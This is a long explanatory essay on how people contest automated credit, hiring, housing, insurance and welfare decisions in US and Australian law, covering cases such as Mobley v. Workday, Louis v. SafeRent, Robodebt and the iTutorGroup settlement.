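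The best evidence on how often this matters is a 2012 study by the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency. In the study, 1,001 consumers reviewed nearly 3,000 of their reports from the three national credit bureaus with expert help. Those who found possible errors that could affect their scores disputed those errors through the ordinary FCRA process, and the researchers compared the scores before and after any changes.

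| Result | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Found a possible error that might affect a score | 26% |
| Had at least one report changed after a dispute | 21% |
| Had a score change as a result | 13% |
| Moved into a better risk tier, which could mean a cheaper car loan | 5% |

About four in five people who filed disputes got some change. Most of the changes were too small to affect what a lender would offer, and only about one participant in 250 saw a score move by more than 100 points. About 5% of all participants had changes large enough that they could affect an offer, and the same share of the roughly 200 million Americans with credit files would be 10 million people.

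These figures are old, and they measure errors imperfectly. A bureau may delete a correct debt because the company that reported it did not reply in time, which would make errors look more common than they are. A bureau may also reject a valid complaint, which would make them look less common. The commission followed up with 121 participants who had unresolved disputes and reported in 2015 that 84 still believed something in their files was wrong. Half of those 84 planned to give up. The participants also had help from an expert, which most borrowers do not have.

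More recent lawsuits have concerned how carefully the bureaus investigate. In January 2025 the CFPB sued Experian, one of the three national bureaus, under the FCRA, accusing it of failing to investigate disputes properly (CFPB, 2025). A year later, a federal court in Illinois let a borrower's claim against three credit reporting agencies go ahead. Orrick's *District court allows consumer credit reporting lawsuit to proceed* (2026) reports that her file showed a growing debt even though the card issuer had credited back the late fees and interest. She alleged that the agencies had not reinvestigated reasonably after she disputed the debt.

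A borrower in her position knows what is wrong and can prove it, but she still depends on someone at the bureau taking her proof seriously. Even if the bureau corrects her file, neither statute requires the lender to reopen its decision, so she has to apply again. If she wanted the loan to buy a particular house, someone else may have bought it by then.

Disputes also work only for facts that a bureau holds. If the lender's staff typed her income as $3,000 instead of $4,000, the error would not appear in her credit report. She might guess from the stated reason, "debt-to-income ratio," that something was wrong, but the FCRA would not entitle her to inspect the lender's copy of her application.

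### The reasons Earnest could not give

Congress required lenders to give reasons partly to discourage discrimination, on the theory that a lender who must explain a refusal is less likely to base it on race or sex. This theory is plausible when a loan officer would have to invent an excuse. Discrimination is harder to catch when a scoring model harms one group through an apparently neutral factor, because the lender can state the factor truthfully and outsiders won't see its effect on the group.

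A settlement with Earnest Operations, a student loan company, shows how much a notice can leave out. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office announced the $2.5 million settlement in July 2025 (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*). Earnest denied the allegations and did not admit breaking the law.

The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance* alleges that when Earnest's employees turned down an applicant by hand, they chose one to three reasons from a drop-down menu. At various times, the menu allegedly lacked some of the factors that Earnest's models used, including the applicant's type of degree, the rank of her school and the school's "cohort default rate", the average rate at which borrowers from that school default on their loans. If the true reason was missing, the employee allegedly picked another one.

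Earnest later used a model to generate the reasons automatically. Sometimes it failed to produce a specific reason, and an employee then had to work out why the scoring model had refused the application. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, the employee had no insight into the scoring model's decision.

Earnest might have refused a graduate with a good income because her college had a high default rate, but given "length of credit history" as the reason. She could have spent a year building up her credit history and then been refused again. With an honest notice, she could have complained about losing points for other people's debts or applied to a lender that ignored them.

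The state's more serious allegation was that Earnest's use of the default rate, which ended in September 2017, made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to lose points. Even an accurate notice would not have revealed this disparity, because finding it took outcome data that no single graduate had. The state could also investigate Earnest's models, policies and internal messages, which no applicant could do. It further alleged that Earnest had never tested its models for disparate impact. If so, the company may not have known about the disparity either.

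Under the settlement, Earnest had to stop using the default rate and school rank. It also agreed to methods for ensuring that its lending models are interpretable and for checking that every reason in every notice is accurate. It must test its models for discrimination each year and keep the data behind each decision for four years. These requirements are unusually thorough, and a regulator can use the records to check whether a stated reason was true.

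The refused applicants gained much less. The $2.5 million went to the state, which could pass some of it on to consumers but did not have to. The settlement did not require Earnest to reconsider anyone's application.

Borrowers can also sue over a bad notice themselves. In *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corporation* (1983), the Fifth Circuit ruled against a car-finance company that had told a refused applicant only that his credit references were "insufficient". ECOA allows compensation and, in an individual case, up to $10,000 in punitive damages. A borrower can win without showing that the refusal was wrong, but winning does not get her the loan. Most courts do not let consumers sue under the FCRA over a missing or defective adverse-action notice, and leave enforcement to government agencies.

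### Evidence of a disparity may no longer be enough

The federal part of the case against Earnest would be harder to bring today. For decades, Regulation B included an "effects test", which made lenders liable for disparate impact even if they did not intend to discriminate. The CFPB removed the test in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a rule published on 22 April that took effect on 21 July.

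The CFPB argues that ECOA lacks the kind of wording about effects that led the Supreme Court to recognise disparate impact in employment and housing law. The effects test rested instead on committee reports from 1976, when Congress expanded the statute. The Senate committee wrote that courts and agencies could look at the effects of a lender's practices as well as its motives. The Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA covers disparate impact.

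The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued in May, arguing that the statute does allow disparate-impact claims and that the bureau had no power to abolish them. They did not ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a law firm's blog, reports that the two sides will file written arguments until 12 January 2027. It predicts that the dispute will reach the Supreme Court and that the conservative majority may well side with the bureau.

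The new rule still forbids lenders from deliberately using a neutral factor as a stand-in for race or another protected characteristic, but a claimant would have to prove the intention. Suppose a lender chose a factor because it seemed to predict default, but the lender's results show that it predicts almost nothing and excludes twice as many Black applicants as white ones. A claimant might have won with those figures under the old rule. Now the claimant needs evidence of why the lender chose or kept the factor, such as an internal message, and the lender does not have to include that in a notice.

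According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the bureau told Congress in its spring 2026 report that it had already stopped using disparate impact in fair-lending cases and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. The change to Regulation B does not affect the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans and still recognises disparate impact. Outsiders can also analyse published mortgage data. States can still enforce their own laws, as Massachusetts did alongside ECOA. The duty to give reasons has not changed, so a borrower will receive the same notice as before, but she will have fewer legal uses for any pattern that she and others discover.

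### Is a hiring score a credit report?

Job applicants have started to claim the rights borrowers have. On 20 January 2026, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik filed a class action against Eightfold AI, whose software helps large employers choose among applicants. Fortune (2026) reports that Microsoft and PayPal are among the software's users and that Eightfold disputes the claims.

The plaintiffs allege that Eightfold secretly compiled reports on applicants and scored their "likelihood of success" from zero to five, according to the National Law Review's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* (2026). Employers allegedly discarded low-ranked applicants before anyone looked at their applications. The law firm Akin Gump (2026) says the complaint describes data from social media profiles, location records and online activity, and labels such as "team player" and "introvert".

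The plaintiffs argue that these evaluations are consumer reports, because the FCRA has never been limited to credit. It also covers reports that a company assembles about people for employers to use in hiring. If Eightfold is a consumer reporting agency, it should have followed the same rules as a company that runs background checks. Outten & Golden, one of the plaintiffs' law firms, says that applicants did not know the reports existed, could not see them and had no chance to dispute errors.

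The argument has a practical advantage. As the law firm Epstein Becker Green (2026) points out, the plaintiffs do not have to prove that the software is biased. They need to show what kind of company Eightfold is and what it failed to do.

The CFPB took a similar view in a 2024 circular, which was in favour of applying the FCRA when employers use information about workers from outside companies. The Trump administration rescinded the circular in May 2025, according to FindLaw. As with the circulars on credit, the rescission withdrew the agency's opinion and left the statute for the courts to interpret. The case has since moved from a California state court to a federal one.

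A win could leave job applicants better off than borrowers in one respect. The FCRA requires an employer to give an applicant a copy of the report before rejecting her because of it, whereas a lender sends its notice after refusing credit. An applicant whose report omitted her last three years of work could point this out while the job was still open.

She would find it harder to dispute the score than a factual mistake, because the score is a prediction. If the facts in the report are right and the software gives her two out of five, no document proves she deserves a four. The FCRA also lets reporting agencies leave "risk scores or predictors" out of the file they show people on request, though credit scores have separate rules. An applicant might therefore see her score if it was part of the report her employer received, but not if she asked Eightfold for her file.

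### New state laws in Colorado and California

Colorado has also moved towards giving individuals information, partly by dropping more ambitious requirements for companies. Its 2024 AI law, which never took effect, would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and to assess the risks of their systems. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it, the US Department of Justice joined the suit on xAI's side, and the court paused enforcement.

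On 14 May 2026 Colorado's governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which applies from 1 January 2027. According to Epstein Becker Green, it drops the risk-management programmes and annual impact assessments and focuses on notice and disclosure when automated technology contributes to important decisions. The state proposed detailed rules in August, and xAI can still ask for an injunction once they are adopted.

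This brings Colorado's law closer to the American approach to credit and gives it the same weakness. Colorado dropped the assessments, which were the part of the old law most likely to reveal that a system treats one group worse than another.

One of California's two sets of rules comes from its privacy agency and also applies to automated decisions from 1 January 2027. It covers significant decisions such as hiring, firing and pay when software replaces or largely replaces human judgment. A business must give notice before using the software this way, and people can ask how the software processed their data to reach a result. The business can leave trade secrets out of its explanation. People can also opt out, with exceptions, including one for businesses that offer an appeal to a human. California's privacy law largely exempts data already covered by the federal credit and financial privacy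 statutes, so these rules will probably matter more to workers than to borrowers.

The other set interprets California's employment discrimination law and has applied since October 2025. It covers software that merely "facilitates" a decision, so an applicant does not have to prove, as the Uber drivers did, that no human was meaningfully involved. The companies that supply the software may count as the employer's agents, according to Holland & Hart (2026). In a discrimination case, officials may also consider whether anyone tested the system for bias. A lack of testing could count against an employer, which gives it a reason to collect the outcome data that a credit notice leaves out. However, the rules do not entitle a rejected applicant to see the results with her rejection letter, and she may have to sue to get them.

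## Discovery in US lawsuits: SafeRent, Workday and UnitedHealth

A rejected job applicant in California may have to sue to find out how an employer's software treats people like her, and she usually gets little through discovery until a judge finds her claim plausible. Tenants, job applicants and patients' families have all brought claims over automated decisions that judges found plausible, but some have still had trouble getting the records they wanted.

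### The steps from complaint to class action

| Step | What happens | What the claimant needs |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | She sets out her facts and legal claims | Facts she can find without the defendant's help |
| Motion to dismiss | The defendant argues that her claims fail even if her facts are true | Enough facts to make each claim plausible |
| Document requests and subpoenas | Each side demands records from the other or from outsiders | Requests that are relevant and proportionate |
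| Objections | Whoever holds the records refuses, often citing privilege or trade secrets | An order to produce them |
| Protective order | The judge limits who may see confidential material | Lawyers and experts who accept the limits |
| Expert reports | Specialists analyse the records | Data complete enough to analyse |
| Class certification | The judge decides whether many people can sue together | Evidence that their claims raise the same important questions |

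A complaint must show more than "a sheer possibility" that the defendant broke the law, but need not show that it probably did. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) sets out this standard in a case against Workday, whose software handles job applications. The judge assumes that the claimant's facts are true, such as "I applied at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50," but ignores bare conclusions, such as "The software discriminates against older people."

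This can trap someone who suspects discrimination, because the facts that would best support her complaint are often in the records she is trying to get. The rule makes sense because discovery is expensive, and without an initial test anyone could use a vague complaint to make a company search millions of records or pay to avoid the search. But some complaints are vague only because the company has told the claimant so little.

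The federal court in Northern California offers a model protective order for cases involving sensitive technology. It allows the other side's experts to read source code on a computer with no internet connection and print limited extracts. Each side must name its experts in advance so that the other can object, as Northpointe did unsuccessfully in the New York parole case. Such an order can address a trade secret objection but not a claim of attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice. If a document is privileged, the claimant's expert normally cannot see it, even under strict conditions.

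### A tenant's score and a refused appeal

Mary Louis applied for an apartment near Boston in 2021. She had a housing voucher, a public subsidy that would have paid much of her rent. The management company told her that a third-party screening service, SafeRent, had turned her down. SafeRent had given her a score of 324 and recommended that the landlord decline her, without explaining how it had calculated the score. She offered references showing she had paid her rent on time for more than 15 years. The management company replied that it did not accept appeals and could not override the result.

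Louis and others brought *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions* in federal court in Massachusetts in 2022 without knowing SafeRent's formula. They alleged that it relied on credit history, including debts unrelated to rent, and ignored housing vouchers. They also cited public statistics showing that Black and Hispanic people tend to have lower credit scores and are more likely to use vouchers.

No one needs to see the code to understand why this might be unfair. In an invented example, the rent is $1,800 a month and the voucher pays $1,300 of it. The tenant has to pay only $500, so a score calculated as if she paid the full $1,800 may overstate the risk to the landlord.

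SafeRent argued that landlords made the housing decisions and that it only supplied information. In July 2023 Judge Angel Kelley let the main discrimination claims go ahead. The plaintiffs had identified a practice and a plausible way for it to harm a protected group, and she did not require them to know how SafeRent weighted each factor.

The two sides settled, and the court gave final approval in November 2024. SafeRent agreed to pay $2.275 million without admitting wrongdoing. For five years, it also cannot score applicants with vouchers in most circumstances unless an independent organisation has validated the score for them. Discovery may have made SafeRent more willing to settle, but no judge ruled on whether the score was discriminatory, and the formula did not become public. The settlement did not get Louis the apartment, but its limits on scoring protect future applicants better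 than a list of the formula's weights would have.

### How Mobley got past dismissal

Derek Mobley, who sued Workday in February 2023, had less information than Louis because nobody had sent him a score. He is a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression. He alleged that since 2017 he had applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening tools, and that all of them had rejected him.

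Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint on 19 January 2024 but let him amend it, according to Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. JD Supra's *OFCCP Week in Review* (2024) reports that he had not stated the kinds of jobs he had applied for, his qualifications, or whether he did better with employers that did not use Workday. Proskauer's *Judge Grants Workday, Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss* adds that Lin thought his own experience was not enough to show a broad disparity.

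Mobley could fill most of these gaps from his own records. His new complaint listed his degree, his work experience and a sample of the jobs. One was at Hewlett Packard, where he was already working as a contractor in a role with similar requirements. The complaint also gave the time of the rejection that arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He quoted a statement on Workday's website that its software could reduce hiring time by "automatically dispositioning" candidates. He also cited research on biased algorithms and a hiring tool that Amazon had abandoned because it disadvantaged women.

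In July 2024 Lin let Mobley's disparate-impact claims proceed. She reasoned that his rejections came from many employers in different industries and that Workday was what they had in common. She compared this to one employer rejecting more than 100 qualified applicants like him.

The comparison is generous to Mobley, because a hundred different people would have different résumés, while a single weakness in his could explain all his rejections. A rejection in the middle of the night suggests that a computer sent it, but the computer might have been applying a simple rule set by the employer, such as requiring a particular licence. These objections would be serious at trial, but at this stage Mobley needed only a plausible inference.

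Mobley's claim of intentional discrimination failed because Judge Lin found nothing in the complaint to show that Workday wanted its tools to disadvantage anyone. Knowing about a disparity is not the same as intending it. She said he could try to restore the claim if discovery produced evidence of intent. An outsider can occasionally find such evidence, as an applicant to the tutoring company iTutorGroup did by reapplying with a more recent date of birth, but it is more likely to be in the company's internal messages.

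A later plaintiff, who had cancer and asthma, faced a similar problem. In March 2026 Lin dismissed the plaintiff's disability claim because the complaint did not allege that Workday's tools could detect those conditions, according to employment lawyer Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*. Bussing doubts that they could. If they did, they would probably rely on an indirect clue, such as a gap in employment, and the plaintiff would have had to guess which one before seeing how the software worked. In June Lin accepted new allegations about such clues in support of an existing disability claim, according to Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. The applicants suing Eightfold avoid much of this difficulty because they do not have to prove bias.

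### Why the vendor had to answer

Workday also argued that discrimination law did not apply to it, because it was a software vendor, not an employer. Lin disagreed, since the statutes also cover an employer's agents. Workday could be liable as an agent if employers had given it the job of rejecting some applicants and recommending others. She distinguished this from a spreadsheet that an employer uses to sort people by age, because the spreadsheet takes no part in the decision.

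At the hearing, the judge asked about a hypothetical vendor that secretly designs its tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer acknowledged that an employer would have to know about the design to be liable for intentional discrimination. If the employer didn't know and vendors couldn't be held liable, apparently nobody would be liable.

The ruling affects access to information as well as liability. Because Workday is a defendant, it has to answer the plaintiffs' document requests itself, unlike SAS, which calculated the Houston teachers' scores but was not a defendant in their lawsuit. This has turned out to be less useful than it sounds.

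### A collective for applicants over 40

Federal age discrimination law lets people sue together in a collective action, which they have to opt into. (A class action usually includes everyone who fits its definition unless they opt out.) In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), Lin approved a preliminary collective of people aged 40 and over who had applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and been "denied employment recommendations". She defined this phrase in three parts:

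- Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the person's application.
- The result was not a recommendation to hire.
- Workday passed the result on to the employer or rejected the application automatically.

One of the tools, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in an application with those in the job posting and rates the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Someone rated "low" could belong to the collective even if a person at the employer made the final decision. Lin left the two sides to work out whether "fair" or "good" counted as a recommendation.

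Preliminary certification is easy to get because it only lets people receive notice of the lawsuit. Workday wanted Lin to demand more evidence because discovery had already begun. She refused, partly because requiring more evidence would give companies a reason to withhold important documents until they had defeated certification. The stricter test comes later, when the defendant can ask the judge to break up the collective.

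Workday said that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications using its software in the relevant period, and that the collective might include hundreds of millions of people. Lin replied that the size of an alleged wrong is no reason not to notify the people affected. In July 2025 she included in the collective applicants scored by HiredScore, which Workday had bought the year before. That December she approved a plan for notifying people.

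### Bias tests, customers' data and Workday's own workforce

The plaintiffs were already seeking the evidence they would need for the stricter test. In their first round of requests, described in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025), they asked which demographic groups were represented in the data Workday had used to evaluate its models for bias. Workday said no such data existed, and Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler accepted this. She asked both sides for further arguments about Workday's internal audits and its customers' applicant data.

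The plaintiffs' lawyers never sent theirs. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026), they also received a list of Workday's customers in October 2025 but had not subpoenaed any of them by January 2026. Lin wrote that Workday's evidence strongly suggested they had been "asleep at the wheel" for seven months. Some of the plaintiffs' trouble getting information was therefore due to their own lawyers' delay rather than secrecy.

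The plaintiffs asked again for the bias tests and applicant data in the spring of 2026. On 29 May, Beeler refused both requests but ordered Workday to hand over some of its own workforce records. Maatman, Brown and Underwood summarise the order in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*.

#### The bias tests

Beeler agreed that the test results were relevant. They were "not the best evidence" of disparate impact but had some value, according to Favro in *AI Governance*. However, Beeler held that attorney-client privilege protected the data, the testing code and the results.

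The plaintiffs argued that privilege covers what a client tells a lawyer, not the underlying facts, and that data scientists had written the code. They also said Workday had given up any privilege by advertising its testing in an "AI Fact Sheet", by showing some test data to an outside auditor and by failing to keep its audit data from 2023 and 2024. Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, a newsletter from a firm that defends employers, sets out these arguments and the reply. Workday's in-house lawyer declared that the company's lawyers had selected the data, that the purpose was legal advice, and that only people who needed the material for that advice could see it. Beeler found that handing over the material could reveal the lawyers' thinking.

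The case she relied on protects a lawyer's choices about what data to compile and how to analyse it, but treats the raw data as open to discovery. Under that rule, data about applicants does not become privileged just because a lawyer has looked at it, so the plaintiffs can run their own tests if they can get the raw data.

A reasonable argument for this rule is that a company that has to give its test results to the people suing it may decide not to test at all, and then nobody will find the problem. But the rule also lets a company tell the public that it tests for bias while withholding the results from the people best placed to challenge them. Houston Harbaugh recommends that companies keep tests for legal advice separate from tests for regulators, and a cautious company might put its most searching questions in the tests for legal advice.

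Houston Harbaugh warns that a company risks losing this protection and having to produce its test data if it argues in court that the tests show its tools are unbiased. Workday has not made that argument. The risk could matter under California's new employment rules, because an employer that wants credit for its testing may have to show the results.

#### The applicants' data

A party to a lawsuit has to produce only what is in its "possession, custody, or control". Workday stores its customers' applicant data, but under its standard contract the customer "owns all right, title and interest" in that data, as CDF Labor Law (2026) reports. Workday may disclose the data when legally required, but customers can go to court to stop the disclosure. Beeler concluded that Workday had no right to obtain the data on demand and therefore did not control it.

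A year earlier, Lin had been more optimistic about the same contracts. She thought Workday could probably get the data needed to notify people, because it had confirmed that it could identify an applicant's skills score if the customer agreed, and the contracts had an exception for court orders. The two rulings are consistent, because finding people to notify is different from a general duty to produce evidence. Still, the plaintiffs might fairly ask why the exception helped them only in the earlier ruling.

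Workday suggested in 2025 that the plaintiffs could subpoena the employers, according to Seyfarth's *Andy Scroggins Discusses Workday Dispute Signaling Shift in AI Bias Litigation* (2025). When they did, some employers told them to ask Workday. Beeler encouraged everyone to cooperate. The Houston teachers had a similar problem with their school district, but they at least knew that SAS had the material.

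#### Workday's own filings

Beeler did order Workday to produce its EEO-1 reports and its filings with the Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs, which monitors federal contractors. An EEO-1 report breaks down an employer's workforce by job category, race and sex. Workday uses the same AI tools in its own hiring, so the filings could show whether it knew of possible disparities.

EEO-1 reports are a poor substitute for applicant data because they cover a company's employees but not the applicants it rejected, and they do not include age. If few of Workday's engineers are Black, its software may have rejected Black applicants, or few may have applied. Lin upheld Beeler's order on 24 June and called it "well-reasoned".

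### Did the software score the 15,000?

More than 15,000 people have joined the age collective. In September 2026 the plaintiffs also sought to represent other applicants in a class action, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). On 10 November Workday opposed the request and asked Lin to break up the collective.

Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block Group Lawsuit* (2026) reports Workday's argument that there is "no evidence" its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the overwhelming majority of people who joined the lawsuit. Workday also says the discovery data does not include ages, so the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age and gave no opinion on causation. Judge Lin has not ruled on these arguments.

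If Workday is right about the data, the plaintiffs have a serious problem. Suppose, with invented figures, that a tool scores 1,000 applicants under 40 and 1,000 aged 40 or over. It rates 400 of the younger group (40%) and 240 of the older group (24%) as "strong" or "good". Those rates would be good evidence of a disparity. But an expert who has the scores without the ages knows only that 640 of the 2,000 applicants did well. If she has the ages and the employers' decisions but no scores, she may find that older people got fewer jobs but be unable to connect this to the software.

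The expert might be able to estimate ages from graduation years or length of work experience, which Lin suggested using in 2025. However, some of the plaintiffs had left signs of their age off their applications, as older applicants sometimes do, so the estimates would be least reliable for people trying to avoid age discrimination.

Workday's "no evidence" argument is weaker as a claim about what happened, because a missing score might mean either that the employer never switched on the tool or that neither Workday nor the employer has handed over the record. Lin could still decide that the plaintiffs had their chance to get the records and did not use it well.

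It also makes the more informative argument that the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had enabled one of the disputed features and at nearly 500 that had not. This suggests that many of the plaintiffs' rejections had nothing to do with the AI. It does not show that the AI made no difference, because people who join a lawsuit about rejection will naturally report many rejections. A better test would compare how often older and younger applicants got interviews at both kinds of employer, which again requires the applicants' ages.

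Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027, more than four years after Mobley sued. If she breaks up the collective, its members will have to bring their own cases, and few people could afford to hire an expert on algorithms over one job application.

### How long a patient needs care

In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, begun in Minnesota in November 2023, two families sued over care refused to elderly relatives who had since died. UnitedHealth had insured both relatives under Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the US health programme for older people. The company's tool nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital by comparing them with earlier patients. Much of the dispute is about whether people or software made the decisions to refuse care.

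The families alleged that UnitedHealth used these estimates to override doctors, and that managers wanted staff to keep nursing-home stays within 1% of the prediction. They also claimed that more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed. Very few patients appealed, though, and like the people in Idaho who asked for reconsideration, they may have had the strongest cases. UnitedHealth says that nH Predict is only a guide and does not make coverage decisions.

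In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law displaced them. He let the families continue with their contract claims because UnitedHealth had stated in its policy documents that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions. The families could therefore get past dismissal with documents they already had, without knowing how nH Predict made its estimates. In September 2025 a magistrate judge refused UnitedHealth's request to divide discovery into stages, a step that could have delayed the broader evidence.

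The contract claims also affect which records are useful. The formula would show how the tool reached 17 days for a particular patient, but not whether a doctor then considered her condition. Staff instructions and figures on how often reviewers departed from the estimate would be better evidence of that. The Uber drivers needed similar information to show that the company's human review was a formality.

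### What officials typed into ChatGPT

In April 2025 the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency, cancelled more than 1,400 grants. Grant holders received form letters that discussed the agency's changed priorities but did not mention software. Scholarly associations and the Authors Guild sued in New York.

Discovery reportedly revealed that staff from the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting group set up by the Trump administration, had put short descriptions of grants into ChatGPT. They asked for a yes or no, with a very brief explanation, on whether each grant related "at all" to diversity, equity and inclusion. They used the answers to help compile a list of grants to cancel.

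The plaintiffs needed the question that staff put to ChatGPT, the description of each grant and the answer. With these, a historian could see that the staff had judged her project on a sentence or two, and that their question was so broad that a passing reference to race might produce a "yes". ChatGPT's source code would have been almost useless to the plaintiffs. The questions, descriptions and answers were also much easier to produce than a model's weights, and easier for a judge to understand.

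However, the plaintiffs won their first ruling in July 2025, months before the details of the ChatGPT prompts became public. Judge Colleen McMahon temporarily blocked the cancellation of grants held by Authors Guild members because she found that the government had probably violated their right to free speech.

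## Challenges that succeeded without seeing inside the system

The Houston teachers and the opponents of SyRI in The Hague, like the humanities grant holders, succeeded without being able to check how the system worked. These cases suggest that a challenger does not always need inside information, but in Houston and The Hague the main complaint was the secrecy itself. Other people have won, or at least got into court, by relying on a formula that was unlawful on its face, a second application under a different birth date, or public lending figures. European courts can also hold an organisation's silence against it.

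### Robodebt and the year divided by 26

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used an automated system, now known as Robodebt, to look for benefit overpayments. It compared the earnings a person had reported to the benefits agency with the earnings her employers had reported to the tax office. Benefits depended on fortnightly income, but the tax office's figures often covered a whole year. If the two did not match and she did not supply payslips or bank statements, the system spread the tax office's figure evenly across the year.

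Suppose, with invented figures, that a woman is out of work for 13 fortnights and receives a $600 benefit in each. She then finds a job, stops claiming and earns $2,000 a fortnight for the other 13 fortnights of the year. The rules let a claimant earn $200 a fortnight. Above that, her benefit falls by 50 cents for every extra dollar.

| While she was on benefits | What happened | What averaging assumed |
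|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight | $0 | $26,000 ÷ 26 = $1,000 |
| Reduction in benefit | $0 | ($1,000 − $200) × 0.5 = $400 |
| Correct benefit | $600 | $200 |
| Overpayment across 13 fortnights | $0 | 13 × $400 = $5,200 |

She owes nothing but gets a bill for $5,200. Averaging is reliable only for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, and people who claim benefits for part of a year usually don't.

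This was clear without access to the source code. A debt existed only if the government had overpaid her in particular fortnights, and an annual average is not evidence of what she earned in any of them. The government also had to prove the debt, so she did not have to disprove it with payslips from years earlier.

Deanna Amato, a council worker in Melbourne, sued the government after it demanded about A$2,750 from her over a student benefit and took her tax refund towards that sum. The two sides lodged the *Statement of Agreed Facts* (2019) with the Federal Court of Australia on 7 November. Later that month the court declared, with the government's consent, that averaged income could not support the decision that she owed the money.

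### Why earlier appeals did not stop the scheme

By then, other people had been winning with the same argument for more than two years at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that reviewed government decisions. Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled in March 2017 that averaging was unlawful and did so in four more cases that year, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes many similar decisions, but the scheme continued regardless.

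The rulings helped almost no one except the people who had appealed. Carney heard these appeals in the tribunal's first tier, which sat in private and did not publish its decisions, so people with identical debts could not find the rulings to cite them. The rulings also did not bind the government in other cases, so it could cancel one person's debt and keep sending debt letters to others.

The government neither appealed, which would have brought the question before a more public tribunal, nor changed its policy. "They just pretended the decisions weren't happening," Shorten said in *Transcript by The Hon Bill Shorten MP*. Shorten was a minister in the government that replaced the one responsible, so he is not a neutral witness, but other evidence fits his account. The official who ran internal reviews of welfare decisions admitted she had never read a key 2017 ruling, according to The New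 Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

Going to court did not guarantee a ruling on the scheme. Amato's lawyers had brought an earlier test case for a nurse, Madeleine Masterton, but it stalled after the government recalculated her debt as zero, and the scheme continued for several more months.

The government's concession to Amato was public, and its reasoning applied to hundreds of thousands of people. A class action followed, and in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) the Federal Court of Australia approved a settlement that included A$112 million in compensation. The government had claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people without a legal basis. It had collected about A$750 million of that, which it had to repay.

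Inside information mattered for compensation. The formula showed that the debts were unlawful, but not whether anyone in government had known. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, investigated that question. Shorten says the first legal advice was that the scheme did not comply with the legislation. The new evidence allowed the class to claim that officials had knowingly or recklessly abused their powers, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) set aside the original settlement and dealt with the new one.

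To challenge Robodebt, a person needed to know that the government had averaged her income, and she needed a statute that plainly required a different method. People can recognise a method from a letter if it is simple enough. If the system had estimated each fortnight's income with a trained model, the legal objection would have been much the same, but far fewer people would have spotted it. A statute that plainly requires a different method is rarer. No statute sets a lender's debt cut-off, so the borrower with the 45% ratio could know her lender's formula and still have no grounds to challenge it.

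### Applying twice with different birth dates

Changing one fact and comparing the results may reveal a secret rule. A woman applied to teach for iTutorGroup, an online tutoring company, and gave her real date of birth. The company rejected her immediately. About a day later, she sent the same application with a more recent date of birth, and the company offered her an interview, according to Legal Dive.

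The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law, sued iTutorGroup in 2022. It alleged that the company had programmed its software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, and had rejected more than 200 applicants this way. iTutorGroup denied the allegations but settled in 2023 for $365,000, or less than $1,825 for each of those applicants.

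The company had already stopped hiring tutors in the United States, so the settlement did not get anyone a job there. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse records that the company may not ask for an applicant's date of birth before offering a job. That ban lasts five years, or until three years after the company resumes US hiring, whichever is later. The company must also train its recruiters if it resumes hiring there, according to the EEOC (2025).

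Her two applications were strong evidence because they differed only in birth date and the alleged rule had no exceptions. Most hiring systems do not apply such a strict rule. Suppose that a system invites 30% of younger applicants and 20% of equally qualified older ones, and that chance decides which ones. Out of 100 matched pairs, about 62 will have the same result for both applicants. In about 24, only the younger applicant will be invited, and in about 14, only the older one. A single pair could easily suggest a bias against younger applicants, and an investigator would need hundreds of pairs to be confident.

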